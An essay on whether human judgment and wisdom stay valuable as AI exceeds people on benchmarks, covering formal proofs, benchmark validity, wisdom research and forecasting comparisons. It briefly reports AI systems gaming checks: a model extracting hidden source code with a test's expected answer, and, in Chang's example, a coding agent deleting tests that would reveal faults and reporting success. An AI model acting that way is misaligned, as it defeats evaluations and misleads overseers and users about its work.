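# Can human judgment stay valuable once AI exceeds people on measures of intelligence?

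## The question and its terms

For most of history people have outdone machines at mental work, and much of their pay, status and political power has rested on that lead. AI systems are now overtaking people on one test of intelligence after another. Most of these systems are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and often train further to act and use tools. A common reply is that deciding well has always taken more than intelligence, and that people's judgment and wisdom will keep them useful at work and in charge of the machines. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what the tests measure, what "judgment" means and what kind of value people claim for it.

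Mathematics offers an unusually clear case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who built one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software tests every step of such a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so nobody had to read the 17 million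 lines. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded on the day of release that all 175,187 modules had compiled without an error, and these checks were also run with the help of an AI coding tool.

A person still had to judge whether the theorem was the right one. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof on four grounds: the code compiles, the proof is valid, the formal statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Software could compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement. The maintainers relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's statement, for the claim that it captures what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

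It is easy to get a statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which denies that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The lines overlook that Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes them. That slip would at least come to light, because no proof of a false statement will compile. Slips that leave something true are worse. *Lean Atlas* (2026) has the example of "3/2 = 1.5": leave out one annotation and Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, which turns the claim into "3/2 = 1", a different statement and a provable one. Buzzard also counted about 38 cases, among 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code, where the code does not even state the paper's main result. (OpenAI had not said that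 it did.)

Sometimes the statement that gets proved differs from what somebody wanted. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, commented in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had posed two versions and that the AI had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version all along and miswritten it, which no proof checker can determine.

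Checking meaning may not be a job for people alone, though, since people and AI have each caught errors that the other missed. In February 2026, *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise the theory of statistical learning, reported three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review until a person built counterexamples. By October, AI was finding errors in human work. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing out 50 theorem statements by hand and reviewing each in depth. They then had two AI models audit the results, and the audits exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50. The two projects are not quite comparable, since the AI was reviewing its own work in the first and other people's in the second. Still, the results matter to people who catch such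 errors for a living. The AI auditors could not determine what a paper's authors intended where its meaning was unclear, so Browning and colleagues wrote to them and asked.

### What measures of intelligence test

For an AI system, a measure of intelligence is nearly always a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks have to be bounded, and somebody has to know the right answer or have a way of checking it. Some recent scores on such tasks:

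- FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has GPT-5 Pro at 13% some months later, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts that model's Pro version at 38%. In September 2026 the figure was 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that achieved it. Epoch revised the problem set in June 2026, as systems-analysis.ru records, so the early and late scores do not cover quite the same problems.
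- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. When researchers built it in 2023, experts with doctorates in the field scored 65% and the best model 39%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on a selection from it called Diamond.
- ARC-AGI-2 sets abstract puzzles of a kind the test-taker should not have met before. People succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, and leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0%.
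- ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

AI models still miss many questions on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but behind it on software. Still, anyone who bases the case for human worth on scores like these has very little evidence left.

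Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the questions or very similar ones, a problem known as contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a fresh set that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the fresh flaws may be harder. FrontierMath shows less sign of contamination. OpenAI funded it and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. With so few problems, the difference is not statistically significant, but memorised answers would be unlikely to produce it.

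A score must also be valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a survey from July, cites a review that found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark it examined, either in how the designers had defined the ability or in how well the tasks represented it. Results can also depend heavily on how a test is run and scored. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when the surrounding software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when the model had only the notes it had saved. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

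Reliability over long tasks is the limit that matters most for work. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which the length falls to about a quarter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure as they improve. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, it called the model a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks", which leaves open how much it improved on tasks whose results are harder to check.

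Margondai and colleagues' survey listed five areas where people still lead AI: reliability over long tasks, novel problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and physical action. Parts of that list are out of date. The survey's main evidence on novel problems was ARC-AGI-2, where it reported that the best systems scored far below people at the end of 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the month before the survey, scores 92.5%. The evidence on learning from few examples is mixed. Language models still need thousands of times more text than a child hears, but within a single unfamiliar game, GPT-6 Astra now learns from less experience than most people do. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to keep their lead in that kind of efficiency. The survey also reports that robots manage 12% of real household tasks, and language benchmarks don't measure physical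 action.

People's lead over AI has held up best on long, loosely specified work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Three kinds of judgment

Judgment here means making a decision that no agreed procedure settles. The word covers at least three activities, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from not distinguishing them.

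Suppose a hospital has to decide whether its policy for men with early prostate cancer should be to operate at once or to monitor them. Somebody has to estimate, from trials that enrolled rather different people, how many deaths surgery would prevent among this hospital's patients and how many men it would leave with lasting side effects. This is factual judgment, which concerns what is true or what will happen, and in time events show who was right.

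Even with perfect estimates, the hospital would still have to choose a policy. It must decide how many cases of incontinence it would accept to save one life, whether a year of life at 80 counts the same as one at 60, and how much cost should matter. These decisions call for goal-setting judgment, which determines what counts as success and how to trade one good against another. If an AI system drafts the policy, someone must also do verification, which means checking that the system used figures for the right patients and read the trials correctly, and that the policy serves the goals the hospital chose rather than a similar goal that was easier to write down.

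AI affects factual judgment, goal-setting and verification differently. Factual judgment is closest to what benchmarks score, and researchers already compare models with human forecasters on it. Goal-setting has no correct answers to score against, so a benchmark can at most measure whether a model agrees with some group of people. Verification falls in between. As the mathematicians found, an AI can catch errors, but only by checking the work against an intention that somebody else has supplied. Margondai and colleagues draw a similar line between "preference-setting" and "verification competence". They add that people do not obviously lose the first by relying on machines, whereas the second probably fades without practice.

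*Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) describes a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The analysis is polished but wrong, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. The paper calls this a failure of contextual judgment and treats such judgment as the human contribution. But whether the refrigerators work is a matter of fact, and a model that had been given the right reports, or had requested them, might well have caught the problem. The example shows that local conditions have to be noticed, but not that only a person can notice them.

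### Three ways judgment can be valuable

"Valuable" is just as ambiguous. Human judgment may improve outcomes, as when fewer of the hospital's patients die or suffer because a doctor reviewed the policy. It may have economic value, meaning that the hospital will pay for the review. Or it may matter in itself that a person decides, whatever the effect on results. A patient who must live with the side effects may have a claim to make the choice even if a machine would choose better, and citizens may think they have the same claim over their laws.

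Judgment can be valuable in one of these senses without being valuable in the others. A doctor's review may save lives but pay badly if thousands of doctors can do it equally well. A hospital will pay for a doctor's signature that improves nothing if the law requires one. A patient has a right to choose but isn't paid for choosing. It therefore matters in which sense human judgment is said to "stay valuable", because each sense calls for different evidence: trials and experiments for outcomes, labour markets for price, and moral and political argument for the last.

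### The argument under test

Turekian and colleagues give a recent version of the case for judgment. AI makes analysis abundant, they argue, and so judgment becomes the scarce thing. They trace the idea to Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which comes from experience and which nobody can acquire by reading the right answer. Spelled out and extended to the question of control, the argument has five premises:

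1. AI exceeds people on measures of intelligence.
2. Good decisions also need wisdom, which those measures do not capture. Wisdom here means handling problems that analysis cannot settle, by knowing the limits of one's knowledge and balancing perspectives, interests and time spans.
3. People have wisdom, and AI lacks it.
4. Wisdom therefore keeps people useful, paid and in control.
5. People can cultivate it fast enough.

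The first premise is well supported for bounded tasks but much less so for long, open-ended ones. This gap gives only limited support to the argument that human judgment will stay valuable. If people lead on long projects only because models are not yet reliable enough, better models could remove that lead without anyone settling what wisdom is.

The third premise does not follow from the second, though the step is easy to take without noticing. Benchmarks fail to measure wisdom, but AI might still have it. Turekian and colleagues distinguish information, analysis, expertise and judgment, and write that AI increasingly excels at the first two while "Humans remain responsible for the latter two." But a person can be responsible for a decision, in the sense of having to answer for it, without being good at making it. The third premise depends on the stronger claim that people are better than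 AI at making decisions, and will remain better than models that do not exist yet.

The fourth premise makes three claims, and each needs support that the first three premises do not give. A person's wisdom is useful only if it improves on what the AI would have decided alone. People will be paid for their wisdom only if it is scarce relative to demand. Control requires the means to notice that something is wrong and the power to stop it, as well as good sense.

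Turekian and colleagues themselves give the main reason to doubt the fifth. Junior staff used to develop judgment by doing the routine analysis that AI now does in minutes, so AI may be keeping them from developing it even as it raises the demand for it.

One part of the case holds even if the third premise is false. Someone who values human decision-making for its own sake can accept that AI will one day be wiser than any human being and still want people to govern. But that person can no longer argue that human decisions bring better results, and has to say how much worse a result they would accept to have people decide.

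## What wisdom is and how it differs from intelligence

The argument for human judgment depends on wisdom being different from intelligence. If the two are the same, a machine that exceeds people in intelligence also exceeds them in wisdom. Philosophers distinguished them long ago, and since the 1980s psychologists have used measurements to test whether a person can have much of one and little of the other.

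### Aristotle and Kant

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. It takes experience of particular situations, whereas a bright student can grasp mathematics without having lived much. Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any goal, good or bad. A wise person needs cleverness too, but also has the right goals, which Aristotle thinks come from good character.

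Immanuel Kant describes judgment in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He remarks that it is a talent people can practise but nobody can teach. A medical student who has learned every rule in the textbook must still recognise which one fits a patient. A teacher could add a rule for choosing between rules, but the student would then have to recognise when that rule applies, and so on without end. At some point the student has to see that a rule fits without relying on another rule, and only examples and practice improve this ability.

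Judgment in Kant's sense, unlike wisdom in Aristotle's, does not require good aims. A poisoner needs it as much as a doctor does. Kant's argument shows that judgment can't consist entirely of explicit rules, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire judgment from examples, as people do.

### Four psychological accounts

Psychologists have produced almost as many definitions of wisdom as there are teams studying it, according to Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. Four accounts have been especially influential:

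- Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin defined wisdom as expertise in the conduct of life. Their Berlin model has five criteria: knowledge about human life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and the ability to manage uncertainty.
- In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wisdom lies in how people use what they know. Wise people balance their own interests against those of others and of society, and the short term against the long, for the sake of a common good.
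- The MORE model, by Judith Glück and Susan Bluck, concerns how people become wise. The letters stand for mastery, openness, reflectivity and emotion regulation, the resources that help a person learn from hard experiences. Researchers look for them in interviews about difficult events in the person's own life.
- Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers formed a task force in 2019 to agree on a common model. They settled on morally grounded reasoning about situations that affect other people. The reasoning is largely metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking: seeing the limits of one's knowledge, considering several perspectives and fitting the solution to the context.

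The accounts differ on whether a wise person has to be good. Sternberg and the task force include concern for others in their definitions, but none of the five Berlin criteria requires it. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compared several measures and found no correlation between Berlin scores and empathy (−0.01). A cold but perceptive person could apparently do well on the Berlin test, though Aristotle would not have called that person wise.

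### Strategies for intractable problems

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, try to explain what all these traits are for. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. They list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable:

- The values at stake conflict and have no common scale (incommensurable).
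- The outcome would change what the person wants, as having a child might (transformative).
- Nobody can list the possible outcomes (radically uncertain).
- Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results (chaotic).
- The underlying process keeps changing (nonstationary).
- The situation lies far outside anyone's experience (out of distribution).
- A best answer exists, but finding it would take impossible amounts of computation (computationally explosive).

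People use two levels of strategy to handle such problems. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. They include rules of thumb (heuristics), stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They help a person get the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

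One of the paper's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. Her object-level strategies are a risk-scoring algorithm, a heuristic of trusting her own judgment, and another of trusting people who know more, but she needs some other way to choose among them. She first shows intellectual humility by recognising that the case is beyond her expertise. She then asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, and considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's knowledge less relevant. Finding nothing, she defers to him. Daphne probably knows more cardiology than he does and may well be more intelligent, but the patient benefits from her ability to recognise when her own knowledge is not enough.

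Under this definition, however, whether a problem requires wisdom depends partly on who is trying to solve it. A case outside one cardiologist's experience may be routine for someone with access to a million patient records, and faster computers can solve some problems that once had too many possibilities to work through. If wisdom is for problems that analysis cannot solve, fewer problems will require it as analysis improves. Conflicts of value and choices that change the chooser are the most likely to remain, because both require judgment about which goals to pursue, which better information cannot replace. The case for treating wisdom as a separate ability is stronger for these problems than for factual judgment.

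### How psychologists measure wisdom

The Berlin test gives participants a short dilemma about an invented person, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry at once, and asks them to think aloud about what one might consider and do. Trained raters mark the transcript on the five criteria. Participants will score badly if they simply forbid the marriage, and better if they ask about the girl's circumstances and the customs around her and admit how little an outsider knows. Grossmann's test works similarly, except that participants read about a conflict and predict how it will develop.

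Self-report scales are cheaper. People rate how well statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" describe them. On one scale, they first recall a difficult conflict with a friend and then answer 21 items about how they reasoned during it.

Each measure is reasonably consistent internally. Glück and colleagues gave the Berlin test and three self-report scales to people in the Austrian province of Carinthia, including 47 whom others had nominated as wise. Pairs of Berlin raters agreed only moderately on single criteria, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.72, but the total of ten ratings had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The three scales had reliabilities between 0.83 and 0.90. The nominees scored higher than the comparison group on all four measures, although the difference on the Berlin test was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled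 for education and vocabulary.

The measures agree much less with one another. Correlations between them usually fall between 0.20 and 0.40, which Dong and colleagues call far lower than one would expect from measures of the same thing. In self-reports, wise people should be aware of their faults and may rate themselves low, while foolish people rate themselves high. Rated answers avoid that problem, but a person can be sensible about an invented girl and reckless in their own life. Neither kind of measure tests whether the advice would have worked.

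### The correlation with intelligence

Across 56 results, Dong and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.12 between wisdom and intelligence, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.17. It varied with the measure:

| Wisdom measure | Method | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Rated answers about invented people | 0.22 |
| Bremen wisdom paradigm | Rated answers about oneself | 0.08 |
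| Grossmann's wise reasoning measure | Rated predictions about conflicts | 0.05 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Self-report | 0.09 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Self-report | 0.08 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Self-report | −0.01 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Self-report on a recalled conflict | −0.10 |

Only the Berlin correlation differs significantly from zero, and it is small. If both scores follow a bell curve, 57% of people with above-average intelligence would be above average on the Berlin test, compared with 50% if there were no relation. Measurement error lowers the correlation, but probably not by much. With a reliability of 0.85 for the Berlin test and an assumed 0.90 for the intelligence test, the corrected correlation would be about 0.26.

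Wisdom correlates more strongly with crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge such as vocabulary (0.21), than with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (0.07). The personality trait of openness predicts wisdom better than either (0.29). Age has almost no correlation with wisdom (0.04). This doesn't necessarily refute Aristotle's view that wisdom requires experience, since people can grow old without reflecting much on what has happened to them.

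These numbers are weaker evidence that wisdom differs from intelligence than they appear, because the wisdom measures barely agree with one another. In the Austrian study, the Berlin test correlated at between 0.23 and 0.30 with the three self-report scales, hardly more than its average correlation of 0.22 with intelligence tests. If 0.22 is low enough to conclude that the Berlin test and intelligence tests measure different things, the Berlin test and the self-report scales may measure different things too. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) traces the differences to what each measure contains: those that concentrate on thinking correlate more with intelligence, and those that concentrate on motives and feelings correlate more with values and well-being. The size of the correlation between wisdom and intelligence therefore depends partly on how much a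 researcher's definition of wisdom emphasizes thinking.

A low correlation could also mean that intelligence matters for wisdom only up to a threshold. In a summary for general readers, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier write that their earlier work suggests wisdom takes only average intelligence, and that having more makes no difference. If so, intelligence would be necessary for wisdom but far from sufficient.

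### Wiser about other people's problems

Better evidence for a distinction comes from experiments in which similar people reason more or less wisely depending on whose problem it is. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who judged other people's disputes well but managed his own life badly. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) reports three experiments with 693 participants, some of whom thought about a conflict in their own relationship and others about a friend's. One scenario was a spouse's infidelity with a close friend, according to the University of Michigan's *How to give ourselves advice as good as we give others* (2014). The researchers scored how far people recognised the limits of their knowledge, looked for compromise, expected circumstances to change and considered other points of view. Those who thought about a friend's conflict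 scored higher.

The researchers then had some participants ask themselves "Why am I feeling this way?" and others ask the same question in the third person, as if watching from outside. Those who took the outside view of their own betrayal reasoned as wisely as those thinking about a friend's, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Paradoxical) Wisdom of Solomon*. The effect was similar in younger and older adults.

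Later work also finds that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, but suggests the effect is modest. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, replicated it with 399 participants. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, pooled 20 results from six studies and found an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, roughly 62% of people thinking about somebody else's problem would reason more wisely than the average person thinking about their own. It is unclear whether the effect is equally strong across cultures. In the three studies in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, it appeared larger among American than among Chinese participants, but that difference was not statistically significant.

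Changing the pronoun they use presumably doesn't make people more intelligent, so something else must have improved. Strong feeling may interfere with all reasoning, wise or otherwise, and distance may only remove that interference. Even then, how wisely people reason depends on their situation as well as their ability. Having a stake made people's reasoning worse in these experiments, which counts against the view that people judge best where they have most at stake.

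### Whether wisdom is only more intelligence

There is a serious case that wisdom is just a high degree of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) presents this case before arguing against it. Whatever an agent wants, it has reason to look far ahead, avoid irreversible losses, and consider the people its actions affect, since they can help or hinder it. A very intelligent agent would therefore do all the things people call wise. Humility fits too, because reasoning well includes knowing how far to trust one's own evidence. Kindness may fit as well. Johnson and colleagues mention the possibility that serving the common good is often the most effective policy, even for the selfish, when people deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect.

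Chang replies that an agent uses intelligence to pursue a given goal and wisdom to question whether anyone should pursue it. An optimiser whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would fill the universe with them. Nothing would be wrong with its intelligence, and more intelligence would only produce more paperclips. Chang also appeals to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If high intelligence guaranteed wisdom, a brilliant agent could not have a terrible goal, but such an agent seems possible.

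Part of this reply is true by definition. If intelligence means skill in pursuing a given goal, then it doesn't include questioning the goal, but someone who uses the word for all good reasoning could count such questioning as intelligence. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it does not establish how often intelligence occurs without good aims in practice.

Chang's more everyday example suggests the opposite. A coding agent, told to clean up a collection of software, deletes the tests that would have revealed faults and reports success. Chang sees this as intelligence without wisdom, but the agent misunderstood its user, who wanted working software, and a more intelligent agent might have realised that. Questioning an instruction because it may not serve a further aim is ordinary reasoning about means and ends. A value of some kind is needed only when there is no further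 aim to appeal to, because finding fault with a final goal means caring about something it neglects. Aristotle similarly held that right aims come from character. Much of the ability to question goals is therefore intelligence, and the rest depends on what the questioner cares about.

### A strategist with a foolish aim

Plutarch tells a story about Pyrrhus, a king of Epirus in the third century BC and one of the ablest generals of antiquity. As Pyrrhus prepared to fight Rome, his adviser Cineas asked what they would do after winning. Pyrrhus answered that they would take the rest of Italy, then Sicily, then Carthage. Cineas asked what they would do after that, and Pyrrhus said they would relax, drink and talk. Cineas asked what prevented them from doing so now. Pyrrhus went to war anyway, and a victory whose losses outweigh its gains is now called a Pyrrhic victory.

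Whether the story shows that wisdom is separate from intelligence depends on what Pyrrhus wanted. He had plenty of military intelligence, but if he really wanted a quiet life, he chose the wrong means, and a more intelligent Pyrrhus would have stayed at home. Cineas out-argued him with simple reasoning. If Pyrrhus instead wanted conquest for its own sake, no calculation could have shown him a mistake. To call that aim foolish, one has to say that glory isn't worth so many deaths, or that the soldiers' interests count as well as the king's. Sternberg's theory allows that criticism, but an intelligence test doesn't measure whether someone's aims are good.

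Few studies have examined whether wisdom steers ability towards better ends, and *Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as limited and inconsistent. According to Dolan (2026) in *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass*, the study found that wisdom plays a part in whether people use their creativity to benefit others or for selfish ends.

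### A humble adviser who is often wrong

An adviser with the opposite profile listens to everyone, looks for compromise and admits uncertainty, but is often wrong. This person could do very well on Grossmann's test, because the raters score how people reason. They would probably do worse on the Berlin test, because two of its five criteria concern knowledge. That may be one reason why the Berlin test correlates more strongly with intelligence.

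An adviser's humility is more useful when it varies with the facts. An adviser who is unsure when wrong and confident when right is useful even if they are often wrong, because the listener knows when to look elsewhere. If the adviser is equally unsure about everything, the listener can't tell which advice to trust. Chang retells a Taoist story in which a farmer's horse runs away and returns with others, and his son then breaks a leg and so escapes conscription. The neighbours call each event good or bad luck, and the farmer always says "Maybe." He is never wrong, but his answer wouldn't help anyone decide whether to buy the horse.

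Johnson and colleagues' account explains what has gone wrong. Metacognition manages other strategies, so it can only be as good as those strategies and the information available. Metacognition should also include checking results, and an adviser who did that honestly would notice the run of errors and start deferring to others, as Daphne did. An adviser who never does this seems wise in manner but lacks an important part of wisdom.

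### Distinct but correlated

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise that good decisions need something intelligence tests do not measure. The tests do not measure what a person cares about, and they measure little of how a person handles the limits of their own knowledge. Wisdom still overlaps with what the tests measure. The overlap is largest for acquired knowledge, which is also the part of wisdom that a machine trained on human writing is most likely to learn.

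We can't infer how wise a machine is from the correlation between intelligence and wisdom in people. A figure of 0.12 or 0.22 describes differences among people, who have similar brains and all grow up depending on others. A system with a different history might be very intelligent but hardly wise, or might acquire both together, and we can only find out by testing it directly.

The fact that wisdom differs from intelligence does not mean people have much of it. Raters in the Berlin wisdom paradigm score answers from 1 to 7 by how closely they match an ideal response. In the Austrian study, people whom others had nominated as wise averaged 3.2, and the comparison group averaged 2.6.

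## Whether AI can have judgment and wisdom too

The argument's third premise is that people have wisdom and AI lacks it, which only a direct comparison can support. Factual judgment is the easiest kind to compare because we eventually find out who was right. Moral judgment is much harder to compare because people disagree about the right answer. Some philosophers also argue that no score could prove that a machine is wise, because a machine that always chose well would still only be calculating.

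### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters give probabilities, so one outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ann puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 90% and Ben puts it at 60%. If the cut happens, Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, Ann scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so Ann beats Ben by 0.15 if the cut happens but loses to him by 0.45 if it doesn't. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

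Over many questions, forecasters get the best Brier scores by stating the probabilities they really believe. If the evidence supports a probability of 70%, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). A good score therefore requires both knowledge of the world and a sense of how far to trust that knowledge. Many psychologists count that sense as part of wisdom.

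### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Software generates half of its questions from data such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on or predict outcomes, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

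Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap in accuracy at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several language models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

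A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. Even parity came early compared with forecasts. In February 2026, the median superforecaster in one of the institute's surveys expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

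The main objection concerns that human score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that the score comes from one set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on July 21, 2024. Events have since settled 57 of their market questions. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own questions, so it beat the market by slightly more than the superforecasters did.

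In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, compares this to a race that the people left two years ago. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although their method depends on discussion and updating. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. The benchmark does use the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of a team. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) still relied on the July comparison in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written on November 19 after conversations with people at the institute.

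Another doubt is whether the AI systems are judging anything. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price, so a system can do well by repeating what a crowd of people already thinks. Good Judgment points to an older model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus worked out how much copying is worth on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 50:

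| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most AI forecasters would have done better by copying the market price. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass as beating the price if tested alone. So the best AI system seems to improve on the market price about as much as superforecasters do, but both started from a price that other people had set.

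### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old human baseline by recruiting people every season. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The organisers choose the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, pool each team's forecasts, and score one team against the other. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries.

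| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

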